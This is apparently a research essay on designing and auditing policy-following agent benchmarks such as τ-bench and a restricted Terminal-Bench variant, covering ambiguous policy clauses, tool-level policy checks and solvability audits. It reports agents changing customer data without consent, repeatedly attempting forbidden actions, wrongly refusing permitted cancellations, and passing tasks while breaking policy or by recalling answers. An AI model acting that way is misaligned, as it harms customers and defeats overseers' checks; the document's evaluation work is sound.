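"If an eligible customer asks for compensation for a delayed flight, issue the certificate if you have changed the flights or cabin on that reservation, or cancelled it, at the customer's request. Otherwise, do not issue one."

An author who prefers the lenient reading could write:

"If an eligible customer asks for compensation for a delayed flight, issue the certificate, whether or not the reservation changes."

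Both versions replace "can offer" with an instruction. A correction is also policy text, and Cao's sentence shows why the author should apply the same four tests to it before adding it.

### Loopholes and annotation conflicts

A loophole leaves the reference answer defensible, whereas an annotation conflict means that no reading of the policy permits the reference answer. Either can cause an agent that did nothing wrong to be marked wrong. Cao recommends tightening the policy to remove a loophole, or else accepting more than one outcome. For a conflict, the reference answer has to be corrected, but the policy can stay as it is.

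Some conflicts are obvious. *SABER* (2025), which includes corrections to the original τ-bench, found an airline task whose reference answer charged a customer for two bags that should have been free. Adding a sentence to the policy would make it longer without fixing that task.

The compensation tasks are harder to classify, and auditors have come to three different conclusions about them:

- Cao considers the clause ambiguous, so Tasks 2 and 27 contain loopholes. (Task 27 is the one with three passengers and a $150 certificate.)
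- *SABER* reads the clause strictly. It treats both reference answers as errors and removes the certificates.
- *PolicyBank* (2026), which looked for gaps in the policy by analysing failures, also reads a dependence on changing or cancelling into the text but considers the rule itself mistaken. It argues that a delay is equally inconvenient whether or not the customer keeps the booking, so compensation should depend only on eligibility.

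Two reference answers treat the compensation clause the same way, which looks more like an interpretation than a slip and suggests that the clause is ambiguous. Cao argues for ambiguity from the disagreement between the original annotator and the τ³-bench maintainers, who removed the certificates, because a trained annotator would not have misread a clear clause. This is weaker evidence, since annotators do make mistakes. The wrongly charged bags, for example, don't show that the baggage table is ambiguous.

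In a disputed case like this one, the author can fix the task without deciding whose label is right. Under any of the three diagnoses, the author can choose an outcome, write it into the policy and correct every reference answer that conflicts with it. Which diagnosis is correct matters more to someone who can't edit the policy, or who wants to report how many of a benchmark's faults come from its text.

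Cao doesn't always separate faults in the policy text from faults in the tasks. The catalogue's only case of conflicting clauses is the "health or weather" limit on insurance. Cao excludes it from the 17 loopholes because the one task that depends on it has an inadmissible reference answer. Correcting that answer would fix the task but wouldn't clarify the clause, which GPT-5 read both ways. An audit of the text should probably count it as an eighteenth loophole.

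### Whether another auditor would agree

The audit depends on judgments about what is "defensible". Cao, the only named author, used AI tools to identify candidate ambiguities and made the final classifications, but does not report whether a second auditor would reach the same ones. Cao acknowledges that the judgments are subjective and provides written decision rules so that others can reproduce the results.

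Those rules don't fully work. Under the rule for the basic economy upgrade, a task counts as affected if its reference answer requires tool calls in a particular order when a single call would achieve the same result. This fits Ivan Rossi's task. In the family-emergency task, however, the reference answer is to refuse everything, so it involves no order of calls. Cao still counts that task as affected by the same loophole, but a second auditor who followed the rule literally would leave it out.

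The τ³-bench revision changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven on Cao's list, which is some evidence that auditors agree. Cao calculates that 29 tasks picked at random would include all seven only 1.6% of the time. Random selection is a weak baseline, though, because auditors look at the tasks that agents keep failing, so their lists would overlap even if they disagreed about the causes.

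The audits aren't fully independent either. According to Sierra's announcement, many of the τ³-bench corrections came directly from outside audits, especially one by Amazon. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a web page for a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks, gives certificates issued without the required preconditions as an example of answers that contradict the policy. This example fits the strict reading, but the page cites *SABER* and may have taken the judgment from there.

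Auditors can also miss an ambiguity. Borkakoty and colleagues built a benchmark around unclear return policies, yet they described the policies of the τ benchmarks as written in "clean, unambiguous language". One correction in *SABER* treats the policy as requiring a customer to upgrade to business before cancelling, but the τ²-bench policy contains no such requirement and doesn't specify whether the upgrade would help. Paraphrasing a rule makes it easy to fill a gap without noticing, which is a good reason to record the exact wording.

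A benchmark's author can measure agreement cheaply. Two people independently mark each requirement as clear or open, and then compare their lists. They should allow for chance. If each of them flagged 15 of the 43 airline requirements at random, they would on average agree on

(15/43)² + (28/43)² ≈ 0.55,

or about 55% of the requirements. Agreement on 80% would therefore be only a little more than half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The requirements on which they differ are worth discussing in any case, because two careful readers have just interpreted them differently.

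### Detecting ambiguity with software

Language models can do part of this search. *Text2NGAC* (2026) translates written access rules, which specify who may see or change which data, into a formal policy. Before the translation, a model scores each sentence for ambiguity. If the score is at least 0.3, the model identifies the problem, writes itself a question about it, such as who provides a piece of information, and rewrites the sentence. A second model checks the rewrite, and the program keeps the original sentence if the check fails.

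The system's decisions about whether to flag a sentence matched human judgment on 50 of 54 sentences, or 92.6%. It flagged between 18.7% and 39.5% of its inputs. If people would flag a similar share, a system that never flagged anything would agree with them about 60% to 80% of the time, so 92.6% is good but less impressive than it looks.

*Text2NGAC* looks for sentences that combine several rules, pronouns with unclear referents, and missing subjects. These faults occur within a sentence or between neighbouring ones. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" has none of them, and causes a problem only when an agent combines it with a clause elsewhere in the policy. Automatic rewriting is also risky for benchmarks. A model could change "after changing or cancelling" to "after the agent has changed or cancelled", which would be clearer but would impose the strict reading without confirmation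 from the policy's author.

Asking for clarification avoids this. In *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025), models had to turn statements about business procedures into formal constraints and ask a question whenever a statement was ambiguous. They could not turn hedged wording such as "may" or "in rare situations" into definite constraints. A similar check might well have caught the "can offer" in the compensation clause.

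How well models detect ambiguity seems to depend on its type. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three ambiguities in each business task and asked four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to find them. Precision, the share of reported types that were correct, varied considerably between types. The task was also easier than an auditor's, because the models had a list of possible types and the exact number to find.

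#### Translating the policy into logic

Another approach is to translate the whole policy into formal rules. *Soteria* (2026) uses 24 logical formulas for the τ²-bench airline policy and prints each one beside the plain-English rule. Writing a formula exposes some loopholes immediately. For the 24-hour cancellation rule, the writer has to choose between "less than 24" and "at most 24".

If a model translates the policy, it may make that choice without reporting it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) had a model convert the airline policy into 16 rules for blocking forbidden actions. The rules gave the expected verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. In a later run of Ivan Rossi's task, they blocked a flight change because his ticket was still basic economy, and the paper says the policy requires this. That may be the best reading, but Cao treats the same task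 as ambiguous. The 33 tests couldn't have revealed the problem, because their expected verdicts came from the researchers' interpretation of the policy.

More elaborate checks have a similar limit. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates the airline policy into Datalog, a language for writing logical rules, and checks the result in three ways. It numbers the policy's requirements to check that each one has a formal counterpart. A model that isn't given the original text then describes each formal rule in English, and the system compares this description with the original requirement. Finally, the system compares the formal rules' decisions in actual runs with those of a language model given the policy.

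These checks can catch a requirement that the translator omitted or invented, but they are less suited to catching an ambiguity that the translator resolved. For example, if the Datalog rule allows a certificate only after a change or cancellation, its English description will closely resemble the original clause, and a judge that also favours the strict reading will accept it.

*interwhen* (2026) adds a mathematical proof. A model writes a specification from the policy, then a checking program in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. The proof establishes that the program matches the specification, but not that the specification matches the policy. The model has to choose between readings of the policy when it writes the specification.

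An auditor could use this weakness by having several models translate the policy separately and running every version on the same cases. If one version gives Noah his $50 and another refuses, a person needs to decide what the clause means. Agreement would be weaker evidence that a clause is clear, since the models may share reading habits, so a person should still apply the four tests to the clauses on which every version agrees. An auditor could test this method by running it on the two τ²-bench policies and counting how many of the 17 loopholes in Cao's catalogue it finds and how many clear clauses it flags by mistake.

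## Deciding which rules the tools enforce

Once a rule is clear, the author can leave it in the policy for the agent to follow, or also build it into the tools so that a forbidden action fails when the agent tries it. τ²-bench does some of each. If an agent tries to cancel a retail order that is no longer pending, the tool returns an error. But if it tries to cancel an airline reservation that meets none of the four cancellation conditions, the cancellation goes through. The airline policy warns that the API, the software behind the tools, "does not check" whether the conditions are met. Some benchmarks for coding agents likewise enforce a rule outside the prompt, by blocking internet access through the operating system.

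### Why only the airline gaps affected scores

Cao's audit allows a direct comparison of the two domains:

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes in the policy | 15 | 2 |
| Conditional clauses | 24 | 13 |
| Eligibility rules with alternative conditions | 2 | 0 |
| Warnings that the tools do not check a rule | 2 | 0 |
| Validation checks in the tools | 18 | 32 |
| Statuses that block further action | 1 | 4 |
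| Tasks affected by a loophole | 7 of 50 | 0 of 114 |

Retail rules are easier to program than airline rules because most of them depend on one status. An airline reservation also keeps its status after a change, so an agent can change it repeatedly.

The once-per-order rule shows how a tool can make up for a gap in the written policy. Suppose Ana has a pending order and wants a larger shirt. The agent calls the tool that modifies items, which checks that the order is "pending", swaps the shirt and sets the status to "pending (items modified)". If Ana then asks for another colour, a second call fails because the order is no longer "pending". The database ends up the same whether the agent thinks the policy allows the second change and tries it, or refuses.

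The rule was unclear about whether a failed call counts. Cao lists the tool as allowing a single attempt, but the status change described in the same paper would block only a second success. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found evidence that only a second success is blocked. When they added their own checks to the retail tools, a bug in those checks blocked corrected retries that the original tools would have accepted. So the tool seems to let an agent fix a typing error, but that doesn't help an agent that reads "once" as one attempt and gives up.

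This design can also block an agent that makes changes in the wrong sequence. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a company preprint about turning policies into tool checks, reports that once an agent changes the items in an order, it can no longer change the order's address.

Cao hypothesizes that a loophole harms scores when the text is ambiguous and the tools let agents act on more than one reading. This is more likely when "policy complexity exceeds what tools can enforce", because complicated rules are harder to program. The explanation is plausible, but two domains aren't enough to confirm it. The airline domain has both the more complex policy and the more permissive tools, so either difference could be responsible, as Cao acknowledges.

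The absence of affected retail tasks is also weak evidence by itself. Five of the 17 loopholes affected a task. If those five were a random selection, the chance that neither retail loophole would be among them is

(12/17) × (11/16) ≈ 0.49.

This calculation doesn't account for the larger number of retail tasks, which gave each retail loophole more chances to matter. But the tools' visible behavior when an agent calls them is better evidence for the hypothesis.

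Final-state scoring ignores consent, so an agent can change data without the customer's confirmation and still pass. Yu and colleagues checked 456 retail runs by a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, against 11 clauses of the policy. They found that 30.8% of its calls to tools that change data broke at least one clause, most often because the agent lacked the customer's confirmation. The figure falls to 13.6% if one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together. Readers can disagree about this too, and the retail tools don't settle it. The choice of reading had no effect on scores. On the stricter reading, 52 of the 239 runs that passed contained a violation.

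### An experiment that would separate the causes

Cao suggests testing more domains or deliberately varying complexity and enforcement. The second approach could use four versions of the retail benchmark:

| | Tools with the checks removed | Tools with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple policy | Version A | Version B |
| Complex policy | Version C | Version D |

Version B is the existing benchmark. For the complex policy, an author could replace "the order must be pending" with four alternative conditions, like those for cancelling a flight. All four versions should have the same customers and the same number of unclear clauses, so that the complex policy is not also more ambiguous. The researcher would run several agents repeatedly on each version and count the tasks where the agents reached different outcomes that the policy text could support.

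If the harm requires both complexity and permissive tools, only version C should have many such tasks. If complexity alone is enough, C and D should both have many, and if permissive tools alone are enough, A and C should. Version D needs particular care because its author has to choose a reading of each unclear clause before programming it, and the reference answers have to follow the same reading.

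Reddy and colleagues ran part of this experiment by leaving the airline policy unchanged and adding four checks to the tools. The checks covered cancellation, baggage charges, the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read a record before changing it. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new trials per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

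That is close to moving from version C to version D, but the researchers counted successes, not disagreements over unclear clauses. In retail, they only added checks to tools that already had some. The added checks made no clear difference, with 40 successes in 64 trials before and 37 after. They didn't test a retail domain with its checks removed.

### What enforcement does to the measurement

An agent that scores higher with such checks hasn't necessarily become better at following the policy. In one airline task, a customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation. Reddy and colleagues report that agents passed it in 16 of 16 trials with the checks and in at most one of 16 without them. With the checks in place, the task no longer shows whether an agent verifies what a customer claims, because an agent that believes the false time can still pass.

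*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* includes an extreme case of enforcement. In its simulated office projects, a program refuses any step that is cancelled, already done or waiting for another step. When the program was correct, a trivial agent that attempted every request scored 100%. The paper concludes that a score under enforcement measures whether the program's record of the task is correct, not whether the agent obeys the rules.

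Enforcement can also hide differences between models. Yu and colleagues tested two models on the airline tasks with and without their own checks:

| Model | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.8% | 46.8% |

The gap shrank from 16.4 points to 0.8, though the comparison is imperfect because Llama also played the customer in its own runs. With the checks, only 28 of Llama's calls to change data got through in 250 runs. The right response to many airline tasks is to refuse, and an agent whose every attempt to change data fails leaves the same database as one that refused. A high score could therefore be mostly due to the checks.

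The agent may also learn a rule by trying to break it. A refused call usually returns a reason, which the agent can use to plan its next step. Gemma had 226 airline calls refused and 116 let through, so it often tried forbidden actions, and final-state scoring doesn't register any of those attempts. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of their gain may come from the refusal messages rather than the blocking, and they didn't test the two separately. The agent doesn't always learn from a refusal, and on one task it was refused repeatedly and failed all five trials.

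A researcher could separate these effects by replacing the reasons with a bare "not allowed". The researcher could also delete the policy from the prompt but leave the checks on. Yao and colleagues tested deleting the policy, but without added checks. If the score hardly changed with the checks on, the benchmark would measure little about how the agent reads its policy. At a minimum, a benchmark whose tools enforce rules should record refused calls and report them beside the success rate.

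None of this is a reason for a company to leave the checks out of a real service. A company choosing a complete system should test it with the checks it will use, but it is a mistake to present the resulting score as a measure of the model's own compliance.

### Turning a policy into executable checks

An author who wants the tools to enforce a written policy has to translate it into code. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM automated this in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025). A language model matches each passage of the policy to the tools it governs, splits the passage into separate requirements, and writes examples of compliance and violation. A model then turns the examples into tests and writes Python code, revising the code until the tests pass or the attempts run out. The resulting guard runs before each tool call and either allows the call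 or returns an explanation of the violation.

The best guards passed an average of 82% of the researchers' handwritten tests when people assigned the passages to tools, and 75% when the assignment was automatic. Zwerdling and colleagues tried the fully automatic guards on the 22 original airline tasks in which the customer's request breaks the policy. Success on a single trial rose from 45% to 68.5%, and success on all ten trials rose from 22.7% to 50%. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised the ten-trial figure only to 27.3%. Guards should help most on these tasks, so we can learn little from the results about how often the guards would block a legitimate request.

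*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses logical constraints instead. It checks them with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. Before each tool call, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation, such as when the customer booked. The solver then checks whether the call is consistent with those facts and the policy. If it isn't, the system blocks the call and returns the conflicting constraints to the agent, which can revise its plan up to three times.

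The researchers needed four attempts to translate the airline policy. In the first, a language model translated it directly and produced code with errors. The second added a repair loop, which fixed the syntax, but the code left out many rules. The third used a commercial tool that covered about 95% of the policy, as judged by a language model, but made many rules too weak. The fourth combined that tool with special instructions and manual corrections.

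The 24-hour cancellation rule shows how a translation can be too weak. Let B mean that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and C that the agent may cancel. The commercial tool wrote the equivalent of

B → C,

or "if B, then C". Now suppose that Ana booked a month ago and meets no other condition. B is false, so the formula places no restriction on C. The solver finds that C could be true and lets the agent cancel. A person reading "can be cancelled if any of the following is true" understands that cancellation is otherwise forbidden, but the formula has to state this:

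C → (B or A or J or I),

where A means that the airline cancelled the flight, J that the ticket is in business class, and I that insurance covers the reason.

Winston and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 four times on each of the 50 airline tasks. The solver reduced the share of invalid calls to change data from about half to 29%. But the number of correct calls also fell, and overall success improved only slightly. A translation that blocks more bad calls therefore isn't necessarily good, because it may also block useful ones.

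### What the translation can lose

A check can forbid more than the clause it came from. Yu and colleagues' software translated "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a ban on using the flight-update tool for any basic economy reservation. Because agents use the same tool to change cabins, the check refused upgrades that kept the original flights, even though the policy explicitly allows them. The researchers had made the same mistake in a set of rules they wrote by hand, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it, and they found it by examining individual refusals.

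The same check would be too weak for an author who wants the restriction to still apply after an upgrade, because it tests only the current cabin. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes the general problem, in which every step passes its own test but the sequence breaks the policy.

Other rules depend on the conversation. A database doesn't record whether Ana agreed to pay $6.25, so a check on consent has to read her messages. Zwerdling and colleagues list the chat history among their guards' inputs, but *PolicyGuard* reports that the guards from their public code have no access to it. Checks on tool calls also can't detect when the agent fails to make a required call, such as when Ana qualifies for a cancellation and the agent wrongly refuses. *PolicyGuide* (2026) therefore tracks the steps a procedure requires as well as the actions it forbids.

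Some translated rules don't work at all. One of Yu and colleagues' candidate retail rules blocked every tool until the agent had verified the customer's identity. That included the two lookup tools the agent needs for verification, so every conversation would have stalled. In a test without automatic checks on the translation, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't function.

A rule can also run without errors and still have the wrong meaning. One instruction was to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the software turned it into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The researchers discovered this by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs. Any author with recorded runs can easily repeat this test.

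Handwritten checks need such tests too. In Reddy and colleagues' audit, the baggage check refused 42 calls, 40 of which the reference answer also made. Unless the reference answers were wrong, the check was blocking the correct solution.

The initial work is manageable for a benchmark with a short policy. *Soteria* reports that each τ²-bench domain took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the generated formulas, although its team later had to correct some rules and add missing ones. Software can help find contradictions between the rules and the tools. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver to search for short sequences of tool calls where a benchmark's compliance checks conflict with its formal description of the tools.

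### Sorting the rules

An author can sort each rule by answering four questions in order:

1. Does the text give one answer in the cases that will arise? If not, rewrite it first, because any check will impose one reading.
2. Is the benchmark meant to measure whether agents obey this rule? If so, leave it in the text only.
3. Can a program determine from the call and the database whether the call breaks the rule? If not, leave it in the text only.
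4. Does the agent need to know the rule before it acts, for example to advise the customer correctly? If so, put it in both the text and the tool. Otherwise, the tool is enough.

Here is how three airline rules come out in a benchmark of the agent's own compliance:

| Rule | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A cancellation must meet one of four conditions | Text only | The benchmark tests whether the agent applies them |
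| The number of passengers on a reservation cannot change | Text and tool | The rule is easy to check, but the agent must be able to explain it |
| A booking needs enough free seats in the chosen cabin | Tool only | The agent can look up the seats, and a failed booking does no harm |

The tools don't enforce the cancellation rule, even though a program can enforce most of it. Reddy and colleagues' cancellation check refused 161 calls, none of which appeared in the reference answers. But a benchmark with this check can't show which agents would have believed the customer who gave a false booking time. An author testing a complete customer-service system would answer the second question differently and might well include the check.

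An author who wants to test the passenger rule could also state it only in the policy. Otherwise, enforcing it in the tools prevents a simple mistake from spoiling a task about something else. The policy should still include the rule, so that the agent can tell a customer who wants to add a child to her booking that this is impossible before it starts quoting fares.

The seat rule is different because it describes the state of the flight, and the policy doesn't need to explain that a full cabin has no room. Leaving the rule out of the text is fair only if the error message identifies the problem and the failed call doesn't count against the agent. If breaking a rule lowers the agent's score, the rule belongs in the text, as CAISI's "all and only" principle requires.

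## Checking that tasks can still be solved under a strict policy

A strict rule can leave a task with no permitted solution. Suppose the shop forbids all exchanges. Ana's script still has her ask for a larger shirt, and the reference answer still contains the exchange, so an agent scores 0 if it obeys the policy and can score 1 only by breaking it. The benchmark's author can easily correct the reference answer once they notice the problem, but an impossible task looks much like a hard one in a table of scores.

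### An experiment with tighter security

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when a policy gets stricter, using the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark in which agents work at a computer's command line. The tasks were in fairly good condition, since the maintainers had repaired 28 of them in May 2026 and, according to the release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026), no task remained unsolved.

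The researchers added security restrictions like those many companies use, and called the result Boundary-Bench. They tested 12 coding agents, each a language model with its own control software, at three levels:

- **Open:** The agent has administrator rights, full internet access and permission to write anywhere.
- **Ordinary user:** The agent loses its administrator rights.
- **Strict:** The agent can also write only to a few folders and reach only 205 approved internet domains, plus its own vendor's.

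Each agent attempted each task three times at each level, which makes 9,612 runs.

The operating system enforces these restrictions without a written policy, and nobody tells the agent about them. The agent finds out when a command fails with an ordinary system error, so the results can't show whether agents read or obey rules. They do show how the severity of restrictions affects a set of tasks, and a benchmark author can adapt the researchers' method for finding impossible tasks to a policy that agents read.

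### The solvability audit

Every Terminal-Bench task comes with a reference solution, a script that completes it. Davidovich and colleagues used these scripts to audit the tasks in three steps:

1. Replay the reference solution under the strictest policy. If it passes, the task is solvable.
2. If it fails, write a new solution that obeys the policy. If that passes, the task is solvable too.
3. If the task itself requires something that the policy forbids, label it blocked.

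A solvability witness is a solution that complies with the policy and passes. One witness per task is enough, because it shows that a run can pass without breaking the policy.

| Result of the audit | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution passed unchanged | 50 |
| The researchers had to write a new solution | 32 |
| Blocked | 7 |

The new solutions varied greatly in difficulty. In a task about summarizing log files, the old script tried to download tools it didn't need from a forbidden site, so the researchers skipped that step. In another task, they had to rebuild a remote login service inside the agent's own folder.

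Six of the blocked tasks tell the agent to put files in a place that the strict level makes read-only. The seventh asks for the number of tokens (word fragments) in a dataset, and the only site that hosts the necessary file is not on the approved list. The researchers chose not to edit these tasks or approve the site, because they wanted one fixed policy for an unchanged set of tasks.

Of the 89 tasks, 39 (44%) needed extra human work. This is some evidence for Toloka's warning that strict policies add checking, but Davidovich and colleagues don't report how many hours this work took, and another policy would affect a different share of tasks.

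The "blocked" label is less certain than the "solvable" one, because a witness proves that a solution exists, while the claim that none exists rests here only on the researchers' reading of the task. Based on the reported percentages, Grok 4.5 passed five of its 21 strict runs on blocked tasks. At most three of those passes can be on the token-counting task, which agents passed at least 13 times without being able to get the dataset, by submitting the right number, perhaps from memory. At least two must therefore be on other blocked tasks. In those cases, either the scoring test accepted work that didn't meet the requirements, or the researchers missed a solution. A benchmark author should investigate any pass on a blocked task.

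### Scoring tests that ask for too much

A compliant solution can still fail because of an over-specified check, a scoring test that demands a detail the task never required. Davidovich and colleagues found five such checks by looking at failed runs in which the agent had reached the stated goal.

One task asks the agent to build SQLite, a database program, and make it available as a command. Under the strict policy, agents built it in their own folder, the build location given in the task. The scoring test checked for the command only where an administrator would have installed it, and all 36 runs failed. After the researchers changed the test to check the agent's folder as well, 29 of the 36 runs (80.6%) passed. The success rate without restrictions was 97.2%, so the policy made the task somewhat harder, but agents could still usually solve it.

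The fault in the test had hardly mattered before, because agents with administrator rights usually installed the program in the expected place. A stricter policy can expose a fault like this by ruling out the usual approach. The same could happen in customer service. Suppose a scoring test requires the figure "6.25" in the agent's messages, although Ana never asks about the price difference. Most agents would mention it anyway and pass. If a new rule barred them from discussing differences under $10 unless the customer asks, those that followed it would fail.

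The researchers limited their repairs to avoid inflating the scores. A repaired test could accept an additional location, but it had to keep every substantive requirement, and the researchers used the same test at all three levels. The repairs raised the strict success rate on only two of the five tasks. Five of the 32 new solutions could pass only with the repaired tests, so without the repairs the researchers would have found witnesses for 77 tasks instead of 82.

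It isn't always obvious which details are incidental. In one statistics task, agents had to install a package and use it to estimate some quantities. Under the strict policy, 34 of the 36 runs produced correct estimates, but all 36 failed because a newly opened session couldn't find the package. Davidovich and colleagues count these as real failures, since a tool that only its installer can find is not properly installed. Someone who cares only about the estimates might call this a sixth over-specified check. The success rate on this task fell from 88.9% to 0%, so how the check is classified affects 32 runs.

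### How much of the penalty was real

Average success across the 12 agents depends on which tasks and tests are included:

| | All 89 tasks, original tests | 82 solvable tasks, original tests | 82 solvable tasks, repaired tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 73.7% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Strict | 59.4% | 63.9% | 65.1% |
| Loss in points | 14.3 | 8.6 | 7.4 |

Davidovich and colleagues report the figures in the last column for the solvable tasks. The other two columns are averages of their figures for each agent. Removing administrator rights, the milder restriction, had already lowered success on the solvable tasks to 66.9%, so it caused most of the loss.

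The same figures can be converted into numbers of runs. Agents passed 457 fewer runs at the strict level than at the open one:

- 203 of the lost passes, or 44%, were on the seven blocked tasks.
- 36, or 8%, were due to over-specified checks.
- 218, or 48%, were on solvable tasks with adequate tests.

So less than half of the apparent penalty reflects how well the agents coped with the restrictions. The blocked tasks are only 8% of the benchmark, but they have a large effect because agents passed them 88% of the time at the open level.

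Blocked tasks also distort comparisons between agents. On all 89 tasks, losses ranged from 7.1 points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. On the 82 solvable tasks, still with the original tests, they ranged from 2.4 points for Grok to 13.5 for Sonnet. The two agents lost similar numbers of passes on blocked tasks, but these made up 13 of Grok's 19 lost passes and 16 of Sonnet's 49. Excluding blocked tasks therefore raised the ratio of Sonnet's loss to Grok's from 2.6 to 5.6. These ratios are rough because each task had only three trials.

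Whether to leave out the blocked tasks depends on how the results will be used. A company deciding whether to tighten its security wants to know how much work its agents will no longer complete, whatever the reason, so the loss on all 89 tasks is more useful to it, provided that the tests are sound. The solvable tasks alone are better for comparing how well agents adapt.

Among the tasks that could still be solved, success barely changed on the 50 whose reference solution survived the replay in the first step, going from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. An author can therefore use the replay to find where a stricter policy is likely to lower success before paying for any agent runs.

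### Adapting the audit to a written policy

When the operating system enforces a policy, a replay that passes must also have complied. With a written policy, a replay can break a rule and still pass if the tools don't enforce that rule. Under the rewritten basic economy rule, for example, a replay of Ivan Rossi's reference answer would still score 1 because the tools would accept the forbidden flight change. Someone, or a program they trust, therefore has to compare every step of the replay with the policy text.

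The replay must also include a conversation, because a τ-bench reference answer doesn't show whether the agent verified Ana's identity or got her consent. A witness for her task must be a complete run in which the agent gets its information from the customer and the tools. Otherwise the witness might rely on an order number that Ana never provides. One of the Boundary-Bench witnesses has a similar weakness, since it decrypts a stored program with the reference solution's password. It proves that the final state can be reached under the policy, but not that an agent without the password could reach it.

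Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, describe a small benchmark that stores such runs. The agent plays a bank analyst who checks customers' identities under a written manual. Each task has a script that follows the rules and at least one trap script that does something wrong, such as reporting a customer as a possible risk without asking for the facts that would clear him. The compliant script has to pass and the trap has to fail, so a task author who keeps both can detect scoring that is too strict or too lenient.

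All 100 compliant scripts passed, so the tasks are solvable, but the agents succeeded in only 8 of 596 runs and may not have had a fair chance. The simulated customer reveals facts only in response to certain phrases, so the score partly measures the agent's wording, as Li and Wang acknowledge. They also limited each run to 25 steps. Under such a limit, a policy that adds confirmations and lookups can make a task impossible even if every rule is reasonable.

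A customer service agent can usually comply with a severe rule by refusing the request, so the rule tends to change the correct answer instead of removing it. If the shop bans exchanges, the witness for Ana's task is a conversation in which the agent explains the ban and leaves her order alone. The author then corrects the reference answer and keeps the task. A task is blocked only if even a refusal would break a rule, or if the rules make each other impossible to follow, as with the rule from Yu and colleagues' software that blocked the lookup tools needed for verification.

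#### Generating only solvable tasks

A benchmark author can also avoid impossible tasks from the start. Rana and Ivanov (2026) did this for 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in *Anchor*. They wrote the business rules as mathematical constraints, chose quantities, prices and deadlines at random, and had a solver search for a plan that satisfied all the constraints. If it found one, their software generated the instructions, starting data, reference solution and scoring test from the same constraints. All 300 reference solutions passed their tests, and an agent that did nothing passed none.

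The software discarded 732 combinations. In 457 of these cases the solver had run out of time, so some may have been solvable, but losing them does little harm when new combinations are easy to generate. A bigger problem is that the reference solution and the scoring test come from the same constraints. If someone writes a business rule incorrectly as a constraint, both will contain the error and the replay will still pass. The method also requires a policy that someone can translate faithfully into constraints, which was difficult even for the airline's cancellation rule.

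### When no agent passes a task

Yao and colleagues inspected the τ-bench tasks with zero or low success, and Anthropic's 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends a similar check. It says that when frontier models never pass a task over many trials, such as 100, this is "most often a signal of a broken task, not an incapable agent". The benchmark's author should then check the instructions and the scoring. The guide also recommends a reference solution for every task, to prove that the task is solvable and that the scoring works.

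The guide gives no figures for "most often", and other evidence is mixed. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the study behind the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1. It reports that success rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mainly because of changes to the scoring tests. The old tests had often rejected agents' valid solutions.

*Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) examined 114 programming tasks that all six models tested had failed. Some had vague instructions and over-specified tests, which might require particular column names that the instructions never gave. But flawed or incomplete algorithms contributed to the failures on 67 of the tasks. The models were older and tried each task only once, so a task with no successes had only six failed runs.

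The number of trials matters a great deal. If agents have a probability p of passing a task, the chance of seeing no passes in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If agents solve a hard but fair task in 5% of trials, the chance that every trial fails is 74% for 6 independent trials, 16% for 36 and 0.6% for 100. Runs of one agent may all fail for the same reason, so the 100 trials should include several agents.

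A witness helps distinguish a broken task from a hard one. In Boundary-Bench, agents had to get the video game Doom running on an unusual type of processor, and they failed all 36 strict runs and all 36 open runs. But the witness, a solution written by the researchers, passed the repaired test under the strict policy, so the task is solvable and we can learn little about the policy from the failures. It's still worth reading a few transcripts to find out whether the agents failed for a fair reason.

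A score that falls to zero after a policy change is more suspicious than one that was always zero, because the agents have already shown that they can do the work. This happened with the statistics task and with the SQLite task before its repair.

However, a task that the written policy makes impossible may never have a pass rate of zero. If the tools don't enforce the new basic economy rule, agents that break it will still pass Ivan Rossi's task, and only agents that follow it will fail. The author should also look for tasks where every passing run breaks the policy.

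### Rerunning the audit after each edit

A witness is valid only for the policy it was tested against. Buchanan and colleagues built software that can rerun a task's reference solution automatically when someone proposes a change to the task. An airline's policy applies to every task in its domain, so an edit to one clause calls for a replay of all of them. An author can do this in four steps:

1. Store a complete compliant run for every task, including the conversation, and a rule-breaking run that should fail.
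2. After each edit to the policy, replay both runs and compare every step of the compliant run with the new text.
3. If the compliant run now fails or breaks a rule, look for another. Correct the reference answer if the permitted outcome has changed. If no compliant run seems possible, label the task blocked and report it separately.
4. After running the agents, read transcripts from tasks with no passes, tasks where success fell sharply, and tasks where every pass broke the policy.

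The replay should use the customer's recorded messages, because a simulated user may answer differently each time. If the edit changes what the agent has to ask, someone needs to record a new conversation.

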